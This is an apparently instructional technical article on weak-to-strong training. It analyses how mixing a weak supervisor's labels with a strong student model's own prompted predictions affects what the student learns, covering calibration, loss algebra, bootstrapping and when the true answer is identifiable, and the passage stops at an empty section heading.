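# Training a strong model on a blend of weak labels and its own prompted predictions

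## Weak labels, prompted predictions and soft targets

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable AI model, the student, on labels from a less capable source, the weak supervisor, which can be a smaller model or a person. Many of these weak labels are wrong. The student is usually a pretrained language model that has already learned a good deal about the task from ordinary text, so researchers can easily get a second set of labels by prompting it with each question and recording its answers. They can then train the student on the weak labels, on its own answers, or on a weighted average of the two. Averaging is meant to preserve the student's correct answers where the supervisor is wrong. However, some of the student's answers are also wrong, and training on them can reinforce those errors.

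### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study a problem they expected future models to raise. Developers steer AI assistants largely by having people judge the outputs, which works as long as the judges can tell good from bad. They probably can't if an assistant produces a million lines of intricate code. To simulate this situation, the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the system being supervised.

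1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels for one half of a dataset, then have it label the other half. Its predictions are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR), which EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on open models, writes as

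PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would get 0. Because PGR is a ratio, small changes in accuracy can move it a lot when the gap is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling model 90%, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. Computing PGR also requires true labels, which researchers have on a benchmark but would lack in the situation the benchmark imitates.

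Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same analogy, in which the weak model stands in for humans and the strong model for systems much smarter than humans. Burns and colleagues name two weaknesses in it. Future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, which may make human errors easier for them to copy than a small model's errors are for today's students. Today's students have also read human-level answers to many of the test tasks during pretraining, which probably makes their knowledge easier to draw out. Both differences would make present results look too good.

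The methods are easier to follow with a concrete task, such as judging which of two chat replies is better. Developers need such judgements to build reward models, which score an assistant's replies during training. The task is also a hard case. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on weak labels alone from a GPT-2-level supervisor, they typically recovered about half the gap on language benchmarks, but usually only about a tenth on comparisons of ChatGPT replies.

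Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a smaller, public version of the task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak supervisor is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student is Qwen3-4B-Base. The training pairs come from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of rated replies. The test adds pairs from other sources to check whether the learned judgement carries over. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on this task, and their best PGR was 0.23.

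*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison between two replies to a user who asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. The first reply says that a puzzle is attached. The second describes the nine-by-nine grid and how to begin filling it in. If the small model gives the first reply a 70% chance of being the better one, the weak label for this pair is 0.7.

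### Reading a prediction from a prompt

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions or chat. Given a text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To get a judgement from it, a researcher writes a text that calls for the answer as the next token. The template that Wen, Ankner and colleagues use for chat replies shows the query and both responses, adds the claim that Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B, and ends with "I think this Claim is", so the natural next token is True or False. Burns and colleagues instead told the model to respond with 1 if an answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Other prompts ask for the letter A or B.

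Next comes a comparison of the answer tokens. Say that the student, shown the sudoku pair, puts a probability of 0.12 on "A", 0.48 on "B", and the remaining 0.40 on all the other tokens in its vocabulary. Dividing each of the two by their sum gives 0.2 for the first reply and 0.8 for the second. This is the prompted prediction. In terms of the raw scores, or logits, that the model computes for each token, *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) writes the same operation for a two-way choice as a softmax over just two tokens:

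p(A) = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B)).

Many methods work with the margin, log p(A) − log p(B), which is about −1.4 here and would be zero if the model gave A and B equal probability. Wen, Qiu and colleagues measure the student's margins before any training, using several prompt wordings and both orders of the two replies.

Normalising hides how much probability the model put on the permitted answers in total. A model that put 0.001 on "A" and 0.004 on "B" would give the same 0.2 and 0.8, even though almost all its probability was elsewhere. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by counting the model as abstaining when most of its probability falls outside the permitted answers. For answers longer than one token, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it, and then normalises across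 the candidates. The scores then sum to one, but a longer answer still tends to score lower because it multiplies more factors below one, a problem that single-token answers avoid.

All of this is zero-shot prompting, in which the model sees the question and no examples. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question, which shows the model the format and the kind of judgement wanted without changing its weights. This can improve accuracy a lot. In the OpenAI experiments, prompting did poorly at most model sizes, but for the largest models, five examples with true labels made it competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. The examples need labels, though, and accuracy fell when Burns and colleagues took those labels from the weak supervisor. A prediction made that way is also no longer separate from the supervisor's labels, since it may reflect some of the supervisor's errors.

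### Soft labels, cross-entropy and calibration

A hard training label names one class, such as "the first reply is better", while a soft label gives probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the first reply is better. Burns and colleagues trained on soft weak labels for both the language benchmarks and chat replies. For chat replies, the weak model scores each reply separately, and a sigmoid function turns the difference between the scores into a probability.

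Training lowers a penalty called cross-entropy. If q is the label's probability for the first reply and p is the student's, the penalty on that pair is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

With a hard label of 1, the loss reduces to −log p. Using natural logarithms, a student that outputs 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, while one that is confidently wrong at 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the student outputs 0.7, and it rises to 0.76 if the student outputs 0.9. Soft labels therefore discourage the student from being certain where the supervisor was unsure, and the supervisor's uncertainty carries some information about where it is likely to be wrong.

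How much information a soft label carries depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. The common summary measure is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by bin size. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated.

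Base models are often calibrated too, at least when the whole answer fits in one token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, attribute this to pretraining, which minimises cross-entropy on text. If a model were 70% confident on some kind of question but right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, and a long training run should correct such a simple error. They also found that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, which optimises for something else, systematically breaks the calibration.

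Instruction tuning can make a model's calibration much worse. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions, using normalised answer-token probabilities. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, tuning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 71% but also raised its calibration error from 0.02 to 0.25. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, saw the same pattern with free-form factual answers, where tuning raised the calibration error of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264. Base models are not always well calibrated, though. The base version of Ministral-3-8B had an error of 0.13 on commonsense questions in Kong and colleagues' tests.

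Calibration matters for blending because more extreme probabilities have more influence on an average. An overconfident student that assigns 0.01 to the first reply shifts the average much further than a hesitant one that assigns 0.4, whether or not it is right. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that gave the first reply a 50% chance in every pair of a balanced set would be perfectly calibrated but would provide no information about which reply is better.

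### From α = 0 to α = 1

Most of the methods can be placed on one scale. The training label, or mixed target, is

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × own prediction,

where the mixing weight α runs from 0 to 1. For the sudoku pair, with a weak label of 0.7 and a prompted prediction of 0.2, α = 0.25 gives a target of 0.575, which still favours the first reply. At α = 0.5 the target is 0.45 and favours the second. The student's own prediction has then decided the label against the weak supervisor, which makes the case an override.

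Plain weak-to-strong training sets α = 0. At α = 1, the student trains only on labels it produced itself. In the simplest version, these are its zero-shot answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues instead start from a handful of randomly labelled examples and search for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others, subject to simple consistency rules (if A beats B, then B cannot beat A). They then fine-tune the student on those labels. Values of α between 0 and 1 blend the two sources, and α can be the same for the whole dataset or vary by question. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) in effect sets α to either 0 or 1 for each question. A trained predictor estimates whether the student knows the answer, and the label comes from the student if so and from the weak supervisor if not.

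Two methods with the same α can behave very differently, depending on when the student's own prediction is taken. A frozen target uses a prediction recorded before training starts, while a moving target uses the student's prediction at the current step. The auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced uses a moving target, with the current prediction hardened to a single class. A moving target can improve as the student learns from the weak labels, but it also feeds the student's output back into its training. EleutherAI tried a slower form of this feedback, in which a trained student relabels the data for a fresh copy of itself. They expected that after many rounds the student would settle on the function most salient to it, meaning the one it represents most readily, whether or not that function was related to the task.

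### What the student already knows

The case for setting α above zero rests on the idea that the model already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted, so the supervisor only needs to elicit that knowledge. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. Training heavily on weak labels can then harm the student. In the OpenAI chess experiments, some strong students trained by much weaker supervisors chose worse moves than the same model did when prompted.

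However, a prompted prediction may reflect the prompt as much as the question. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, minimal changes to the instructions skewed zero-shot performance. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used a highly optimised prompt on three tasks, including chat comparison, and still found that zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing. Yet their search for mutually predictable labels, run on the same pretrained models, matched training on true labels on two of the three tasks. The models had knowledge that a well-made prompt failed to elicit, which is a problem for any method that treats the prompted answer as a record of the student's knowledge.

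Sometimes no prompt would help. The same researchers built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their method did no better than chance, as they intended, because mentioning the sun had nothing to do with how the model judges poems. The model can learn that kind of preference only from the supervisor's labels, however many errors they contain.

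## What a mixed target teaches, worked out from the loss

For a question with two possible answers, a few lines of algebra on the cross-entropy loss show where frozen and moving targets leave the student. Three probabilities enter, all for the same answer (say, that the first of two chat replies is better):

- w is the weak label.
- s is the student's prompted prediction, frozen before training.
- p is the student's current output, which training changes.

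Take a pair with w = 0.30 and s = 0.90. The supervisor leans towards the second reply, while the student, when prompted, strongly favours the first. Suppose training can change p on this pair without affecting any other pair. Real students don't allow this, because one set of weights produces all their answers, but the simple case shows the value towards which each loss moves p.

### Frozen blends

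The student computes p from a logit z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the training label is t, the slope of the loss in z is

dL/dz = p − t.

Gradient descent therefore moves p towards t and stops when they are equal. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, show that the same difference between p and t appears in the gradient of a deep network with any number of classes. They also show that a wrong label affects the gradient only through this difference.

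For a frozen blend, t is (1 − α)w + αs, so the student ends at

p = (1 − α)w + αs.

In the example this is 0.30 + 0.60α. At α = 0.25 the student ends at 0.45 and still picks the second reply. The label flips once α exceeds 1/3, and at α = 0.5 the student ends at 0.60. In general, when the two sources disagree, an override needs

α > |w − 0.5| / (|w − 0.5| + |s − 0.5|),

which is the supervisor's share of the total confidence. A hesitant student with s = 0.60 would need α above 2/3 to override the same weak label. Rounding matters too. If w were a hard 0, a student at 0.90 would need α above 0.56, and no student could override it with α below one half. Hard weak labels are harder to override whether or not they are correct.

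There is a second way to describe the same training run. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the loss on the blend splits into (1 − α) times the loss on w plus α times the loss on s. The second part is, up to a constant, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(s‖p) = s log(s/p) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

It is zero when p equals s and grows as they separate. Dropping the constant and dividing by 1 − α leaves

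CE(w, p) + [α/(1 − α)] × KL(s‖p),

where CE is cross-entropy. A frozen blend is thus ordinary weak-label training plus a penalty for moving away from the prompted prediction. The penalty has a strength of 1/3 at α = 0.25, 1 at α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 0.75. Put as votes, α = 0.25 gives the prompt one vote for every three from the supervisor.

Speech researchers used this equivalence a decade before weak-to-strong training. *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) presents a way to adapt a large speech recogniser with only a little new data. The method penalises the adapted model for departing from the original model's output distribution. The paper shows that this is equivalent to changing the training targets in an otherwise standard procedure.

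The penalty applies only to the student's two-way answer to each training question, so it does not keep the weights near their starting values or protect the model's other outputs from change. It also pulls the student toward s as recorded, including any bias from the prompt's wording.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The usual blend is a weighted average of probabilities, but it is also possible to average the logarithms of the odds. An answer with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the supervisor's odds in the example are 3 to 7 and the student's are 9 to 1. Their logarithms are −0.85 and 2.20, with a midpoint of about 0.68. That converts back to a probability of 0.66, slightly above the 0.60 from averaging probabilities.

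Multiplying the odds gives 27 to 7, or a probability of 0.79. Bayes' rule gives this product if both answers are equally likely beforehand, both sources are calibrated, and their errors are independent given the true answer. When both sources assign 0.70 to the same answer, either averaging method gives 0.70, but multiplying the odds gives 0.84 because it counts the second opinion as new evidence. That extra confidence is unjustified if the student and the supervisor learned the same mistake from similar text.

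The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds matters most when the student is overconfident. With w = 0.30, raising s from 0.90 to 0.999 lowers the α needed for an override from 0.33 to 0.29 with averaged probabilities, and from 0.28 to 0.11 with averaged log-odds. A log-odds blend with an overconfident instruction-tuned student can therefore override the weak label at a small mixing weight. If the weak label is hard, however, its log-odds are infinite, so no α below 1 can override it in a log-odds blend.

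Averaging the probabilities minimises the weighted sum of KL(w‖p) and KL(s‖p), while averaging the log-odds minimises the same sum with the arguments swapped, KL(p‖w) and KL(p‖s). Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, compared the two directions of KL using weak labels only. They argue that the usual direction, KL(w‖p), makes the student match all of the supervisor's distribution, including its unreliable low-probability parts, while the reversed direction makes the student concentrate on answers the supervisor is confident about. In their GPT-2 experiments on judging chat replies, the reversed KL produced the better student in all 12 settings. But with a single weak label and no blend, both directions have their minimum at p = w, so the advantage must come from something the one-question algebra leaves out, such as the errors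 a student makes when it cannot fit every label exactly.

### Soft targets that move with the student

Training on a mixture of a noisy label and the model's current prediction goes back to Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, who worked on image recognition. Their reasoning was that a model's predictions become more trustworthy as it learns, so it can partly relabel its own data during training. Their soft version uses the loss

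−Σ [βt_k + (1 − β)q_k] log q_k,

where t_k is the given label for class k, q_k is the current prediction, and the sum runs over the classes. Here β is the weight on the label, so α = 1 − β. By the account of Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, the original work used α = 0.05 for the soft version, which is a very light touch.

In the binary case the target is (1 − α)w + αp. Since p appears in both the target and the prediction, the outcome depends on whether the code differentiates through the target or stops the gradient there and treats the target as a fixed number at each step.

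**If gradients flow through the target**, the extra term in the loss is α times the entropy of p,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

as both Reed and colleagues and EleutherAI point out. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so penalising it rewards confidence in either answer.

Entropy minimisation comes from a different problem, learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio penalised uncertain predictions on the unlabelled examples. This makes sense if the classes are well separated, because a good classifier should then rarely be unsure. On simulated data with well-separated classes, the penalty cut the average error of logistic regression from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every label was known. When the class boundary instead ran through the middle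 of each cluster, cross-validation chose a penalty close to zero, so it did no harm. Weak-to-strong training lacks that safeguard because only weak labels are available for tuning the penalty.

The slope for the binary loss is

dL/dz = (1 − α)(p − w) − αp(1 − p)z.

The last term pushes p away from 0.5, an effect that *Temporal Calibrated Regularization for Robust Noisy Label Learning* (2020) derives for any number of classes. The push is weak, never exceeding about 0.22α, and it fades as p approaches 0 or 1. For any α up to one half, the loss has a single resting point, which lies on the weak label's side of 0.5. In the example with α = 0.5, the student ends near 0.10 wherever it starts, so adding its own prediction to the target makes it more confident in the supervisor's answer. Only a larger α can create a second resting point. At α = 0.75, a student that starts above roughly 0.6 settles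 near 0.90.

This may partly explain why Burns and colleagues found that an entropy penalty generally did less well in fine-tuning than their auxiliary confidence loss, which hardens the prediction first.

**If the program stops gradients at the target**, the slope is

p − [(1 − α)w + αp] = (1 − α)(p − w).

The student still ends at w. The only difference is that each step is 1 − α times as large. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales gradients by their typical size, removes most of that difference.

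The same effect is easier to see if the student fits each set of targets fully before computing the next. Starting from 0.90 with α = 0.5, its outputs on the example are 0.60, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0.30. The first round matches the frozen blend. Later rounds shrink the contribution of the student's original prediction, because each new target mixes the weak label with an output that has already moved toward it.

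Arazo and colleagues provide a check with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. After they redrew half the training labels at random, ordinary training and soft bootstrapping with α = 0.05 both finished at 55.9% accuracy.

Other moving blends can be analysed in the same way. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues set the target to the normalised product of the weak and student probabilities, with gradients stopped, and also tried a geometric mean. The geometric mean averages log-odds, so its only resting point is again w, and it gave no boost in their tests. The product moves the student all the way to certainty in the supervisor's answer, but slowly. For a student at 0.90 in the example, the target is 0.79 and the pull on the logit is 0.11, against 0.60 in plain weak-label training, so a short run could end with the student still favouring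 its original answer. The product beat plain training on two language tasks, but it performed poorly compared with the auxiliary confidence loss.

### Hard targets that move with the student

The hard version of bootstrapping replaces the current prediction with its most likely class. For a binary label and a threshold of 0.5, the target becomes

- (1 − α)w + α while p is above 0.5,
- (1 − α)w while p is below 0.5.

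Burns and colleagues rewrite their auxiliary confidence loss in this form, with a threshold that adapts to each batch. It no longer matters whether gradients flow through the hardened prediction or are stopped, because that prediction stays constant under small changes in p.

Each formula also gives a possible resting point, provided that its value lies on the side of 0.5 where the formula applies. The upper resting point exists if w > (0.5 − α)/(1 − α), and the lower one exists if w < 0.5/(1 − α). When both exist, the student goes to the one on the side of 0.5 where it started.

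At α = 0.25, both stable points exist only if w lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, the supervisor is confident enough that the student ends up agreeing with it from any starting point. The example, with w = 0.30, is just outside. A student starting at 0.90 has a target of 0.475, so its prediction drifts down and crosses 0.5 on the way. Its hardened prediction then changes from 1 to 0, which lowers the target to 0.225. The student settles there, more certain of the second reply than the supervisor was.

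At α = 0.5, the student can stay on its side of 0.5 for any weak label w strictly between 0 and 1. With w = 0.3, a student that starts at 0.90 or 0.51 moves to 0.65 and stays there, while one that starts at 0.49 moves to 0.15. A starting difference of two percentage points, between 0.49 and 0.51, therefore grows to fifty. For α above 0.5, even a hard weak label cannot move the student across 0.5.

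The table gives the end points for w = 0.30. A frozen target uses the starting prediction as s.

| Training target | Start 0.90, α = 0.5 | Start 0.55, α = 0.5 | Start 0.90, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, averaged probabilities | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Frozen, averaged log-odds | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Moving soft, gradients flow | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Moving soft, gradients stopped | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
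| Moving hard, threshold 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Frozen blends and hard moving ones differ in the middle column, where the student starts at 0.55 and only slightly favors the first reply. A frozen blend preserves that low confidence, so the more confident supervisor determines which reply the blend favors. The hard moving target discards the student's degree of confidence and treats 0.55 like 0.90.

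So with a large enough α, the student's starting prediction decides the outcome. If the first reply is better, the student has avoided the supervisor's mistake. If the second is better, the weak label was right and the student has kept its own error. More training on that label will not help, because the slope at the resting point is zero. The loss is identical in both cases because it does not depend on which reply is actually better. Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional agent".

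The meaning of the student's first predictions depends on the set-up. For the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues gave the student a new two-way output layer, copied from the weights that score the tokens "0" and "1", so its first outputs reflect a preference the pretrained model already had. For chat replies they copied the weights of an arbitrary token, so the first scores don't reflect such a preference. They also raised α gradually from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. In the example, with a fixed threshold of 0.5, a student needs α above about 0.29 to stay on its side of the threshold. The largest students would reach that weight after about 8% of training and the others after about 11%. By then, training on the weak labels has already influenced the prediction that the target reinforces.

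Soft and hard bootstrapping are two ends of a range. Reed and colleagues note that multiplying the logits by a factor T before computing the target gives the soft version at T = 1 and approaches the hard one as T grows. With gradients stopped and a weak label of 0.5, two resting points appear once α × T exceeds 1, so at α = 0.5 the student can stay on the side of 0.5 where it started only if T is greater than 2. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) gives some theoretical support for sharpening. In a simplified linear model with noisy labels, it finds that the best soft targets for retraining are consistently more extreme than the model's own probabilities.

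### Shared weights and short training runs

The analysis so far treats each question separately, but a student that changes its answer to one question usually changes its answers to similar ones. Suppose it represents ten questions in nearly the same way, and the first answer is correct for all of them. The supervisor gives that answer a probability of 0.9 on seven questions and 0.1 on the other three. If the student cannot tell the two groups apart, it fits the average label, 0.66, and answers all ten correctly without any blending. A mixed target matters more where the supervisor makes the same mistake on a whole class of questions, because averaging cannot remove an error that every label shares. Likewise, averaging tends to cancel scattered mistakes in the student's prompted predictions but does not remove a bias shared across questions.

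The timing of a moving target also matters because the weights are shared. Liu and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier separating two clusters of points, some with random labels. Early in training, the correctly labelled majority dominates the gradient, and accuracy on the mislabelled points rises from about one half to nearly 100%. As the student fits the correct labels, their p − t shrinks towards zero. The wrong labels then dominate the gradient, and the student eventually memorises them. A moving target introduced between those stages could include better answers than the student had at the start. But the proof relies on random errors, and Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors depend on the question, which makes them much harder to deal with.

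A soft target does not preserve those better answers indefinitely. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty towards targets computed from the model's past outputs led to overfitting. They instead used a penalty whose gradient cancels the pull of labels that contradict the earlier predictions. The one-question algebra also suggests that if the target is a running average of past outputs, it eventually matches the student's predictions, and both can settle only at w.

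Hard targets with a small fixed weight do little better when the labels are hard too. In the CIFAR-10 test, hard bootstrapping at α = 0.2 finished at 56.4%, half a point above ordinary training, as expected when the weight is too small for the network's prediction to override a hard label. Arazo and colleagues then set α separately for each example, to the probability that its label was wrong, estimated from how high its loss was. The network's prediction could now override a suspect label, and final accuracy rose to 65.0%. But if most of the targets come from the network, it can lower the loss by predicting the same class for everything, so the researchers had to add a term that discouraged this. Even with that term, at 90% label noise, one version of their method that also blended pairs of images finished at 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

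Training also usually stops long before the student reaches a resting point. Burns and colleagues observe that with unlimited data, plain weak-label training should produce perfect imitation of the supervisor, but in the binary tasks they trained for only one or two passes through the data. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the first pass was over. Larger students also reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to do so. A strong student may therefore still predict the correct answer where the weak label is wrong, simply because it lacked both the time and the features to fit the error. In that case, a blend that only slows the student's approach to w could still raise accuracy, so a good result would not show that the loss had a resting point at the truth.

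Once examples share weights, even the natural range of α from 0 to 1 can be too narrow. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, analyse a linear model that is retrained on a mixture of the original labels and its own fitted predictions. Ridge regression shrinks the model's coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting, and fitting the model to its own predictions shrinks them again. The mixing weight moves the final model along a straight line between the once-shrunk and twice-shrunk versions. The weight with the lowest test error is

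α* = (R − C)/D,

where R is the original model's mean squared error, C is the average product of the two versions' errors, and D is the mean squared difference between their predictions. When the first fit shrank the coefficients too much, α* is negative and undoes part of the shrinkage. With very noisy labels it can exceed 1, which gives the labels a negative weight. On the real datasets they tried, α* fell between 0 and 1 only for a narrow range of shrinkage settings.

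*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) finds a similar effect in classification. When a model retrains on its own soft predictions, averaging across examples can move the new predictions in the right direction, but not far enough to correct any wrong answers. A weight above 1 moves them further in that direction, and with a suitable weight the student can approach 100% accuracy as the dataset grows. Such a weight can push the target for a single question above the maximum probability of 1. In the example, α = 1.5 would give a target of 1.20. But in both of these analyses, the model's own predictions come from fitting the same noisy labels, whereas a pretrained student's prompted predictions bring in information from elsewhere.

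## Theory of when blending can recover the truth

Whether a blend improves on the weak labels depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor.

### Counting disagreements

When two sources disagree on a binary question, exactly one of them is right. Each override therefore either corrects a wrong label or makes a correct one wrong, so overriding a set of labels raises accuracy only if the student is right on more than half of that set. Suppose a blend overrides 100 labels out of 1,000. If the student is right on 80 of them, the blend corrects 80 labels and makes 20 wrong, so accuracy rises by six points. If the student is right on only 40, accuracy falls by two points.

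A student that is more accurate than its supervisor overall must be right on more than half of their disagreements. But a blend usually overrides the supervisor in only some of these, mainly where the student is confident and the supervisor is not, and the student may be right less often in those cases.

The overlap between the two sets of errors also matters. If the weak labels are wrong on 25% of questions and the prompted predictions on 20%, and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of questions. If the two sources share many mistakes, both might be wrong on 15%.

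| Share of questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 70% |
| Only the student right | 20% | 10% |
| Only the supervisor right | 15% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 15% |

Someone who always knew which source to trust would reach 95% accuracy with independent errors and 85% with overlapping ones. Accuracy is lower with overlapping errors because the sources disagree less often, so there are fewer errors that one source can correct in the other. However, the student is right in a larger share of the disagreements when errors overlap (10 out of 15, or 67%) than when they are independent (20 out of 35, or 57%).

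Nobody has a perfect chooser. If the labels are hard and errors are equally common for both answers, the best available rule in either case is to take the student's answer on every disagreement. That gives 80% accuracy, the same as the student alone, so the weak labels add nothing. Doing better requires some signal about individual questions, and a blend uses confidence. The blend can move from 80% towards 95% only if the student tends to be more confident when it is right. If the wording of the prompt makes the student confidently prefer longer replies, the overrides it makes most confidently may be the least accurate.

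The same counts also give the mixing weight with the lowest squared error. Dang and colleagues use the formula α* = (R − C)/D, which needs only two fixed predictors. When both sources give hard labels, R is the supervisor's error rate, C is the rate at which both are wrong, and D is the rate at which they disagree. The best weight is then (0.25 − 0.05)/0.35 = 0.57 with independent errors and (0.25 − 0.15)/0.15 = 0.67 with overlapping ones. In both cases, it equals the share of disagreements on which the student is right.

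### Two sets of labels are not enough

That share is hard to learn without true labels. A researcher can tabulate how often the supervisor and student give each of the four possible pairs of answers, but these proportions add up to one, so the table provides only three independent numbers. The five unknowns are how often the first answer is correct and each source's error rates when the first answer is correct and when the second is. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* explains that epidemiologists have the same problem when they use two diagnostic tests without a reliable reference.

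For example, suppose each answer is correct half the time and the two sources agree on 65% of questions, with agreements and disagreements split evenly between the answers. At least three explanations fit:

- The supervisor is wrong on 25% of questions and the student on 20%, independently.
- The supervisor is wrong on 20% and the student on 25%, independently.
- The supervisor is never wrong and the student is wrong on 35%.

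Overriding every disagreement would raise label accuracy by 5 points under the first explanation, but lower it by 5 under the second and by 35 under the third. Collecting more unlabelled questions would only make the same table more precise.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for a student trained on a weighted mix of two supervisors' labels. They construct two possible truths consistent with the same unlabelled data. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 under one truth, and 3/8 and 5/8 under the other. Training on the first supervisor's labels produces a student better than that supervisor under one truth and worse under the other. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* gives a simpler case, in which the truth could be either predictor plus random noise, so the best mixing weight could be 0 or 1.

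A third labeller can resolve the ambiguity. With K labellers, the table has 2^K − 1 free numbers and there are 2K + 1 unknowns, as *Integration of Distinct Analysis Strategies Improves Tissue-Trait Association Identification* notes for statistical methods in genetics. At K = 3, both counts are seven. The approach belongs to a tradition of inferring each labeller's reliability from patterns of agreement, which Li and Cai trace to Dawid and Skene in 1979.

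The calculation is short if the two answers are equally common and each source is equally accurate on both. Let a be twice a source's accuracy minus one, so that a coin flip has a = 0 and a perfect source has a = 1. If errors are independent, the agreement rate of any two sources minus their disagreement rate is the product of their values of a. For the supervisor and student in the example, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A third source with 70% accuracy has a = 0.4, which gives 0.20 with the supervisor and 0.24 with the student. A researcher who knows only these three products can recover the supervisor's reliability:

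a² = (0.30 × 0.20)/0.24 = 0.25.

So a = 0.5, and the supervisor's accuracy is 75%. But a = −0.5 also solves the equation, which would make every source wrong more often than right. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* describes such "mirror images" in genetic testing, where outside knowledge usually makes the right choice obvious. Here, someone has to assume that the labels are mostly correct.

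The method also assumes that the three sources make independent errors given the true answer. The genetics paper calls this assumption "uncheckable but usually justifiable". *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* justifies it by noting that its three tests detect different antigens or antibodies. The assumption is much harder to defend for language models trained on similar text, and harder still for two prompts given to one model.

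The formula can fail when the third labeller is a second prompt to the same student. Suppose both prompts give 80% accuracy but agree on 90% of questions because they share most of their errors. The formula then estimates the first prompt's accuracy at 95% and the supervisor's at 67%, when the true figures are 80% and 75%. The bias shared by the prompts inflates the student's estimated accuracy, so a blend based on these estimates would give the student far too much weight.

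Using a few true labels to set the blend weight is safer. *Prediction-Only Distillation* proves that an independent labelled sample can estimate the best weight for two fixed predictors, and that the sample needn't grow with the number of input features. For binary labels, checking a random sample of the cases where the two predictors disagree is enough. If the student is right in 57% of these cases, it takes about 200 checks for that rate to be two standard errors above one half. If it is right in 67%, it takes about 35. Even this small sample requires people who can reliably judge the answers.

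### When both sources are biased

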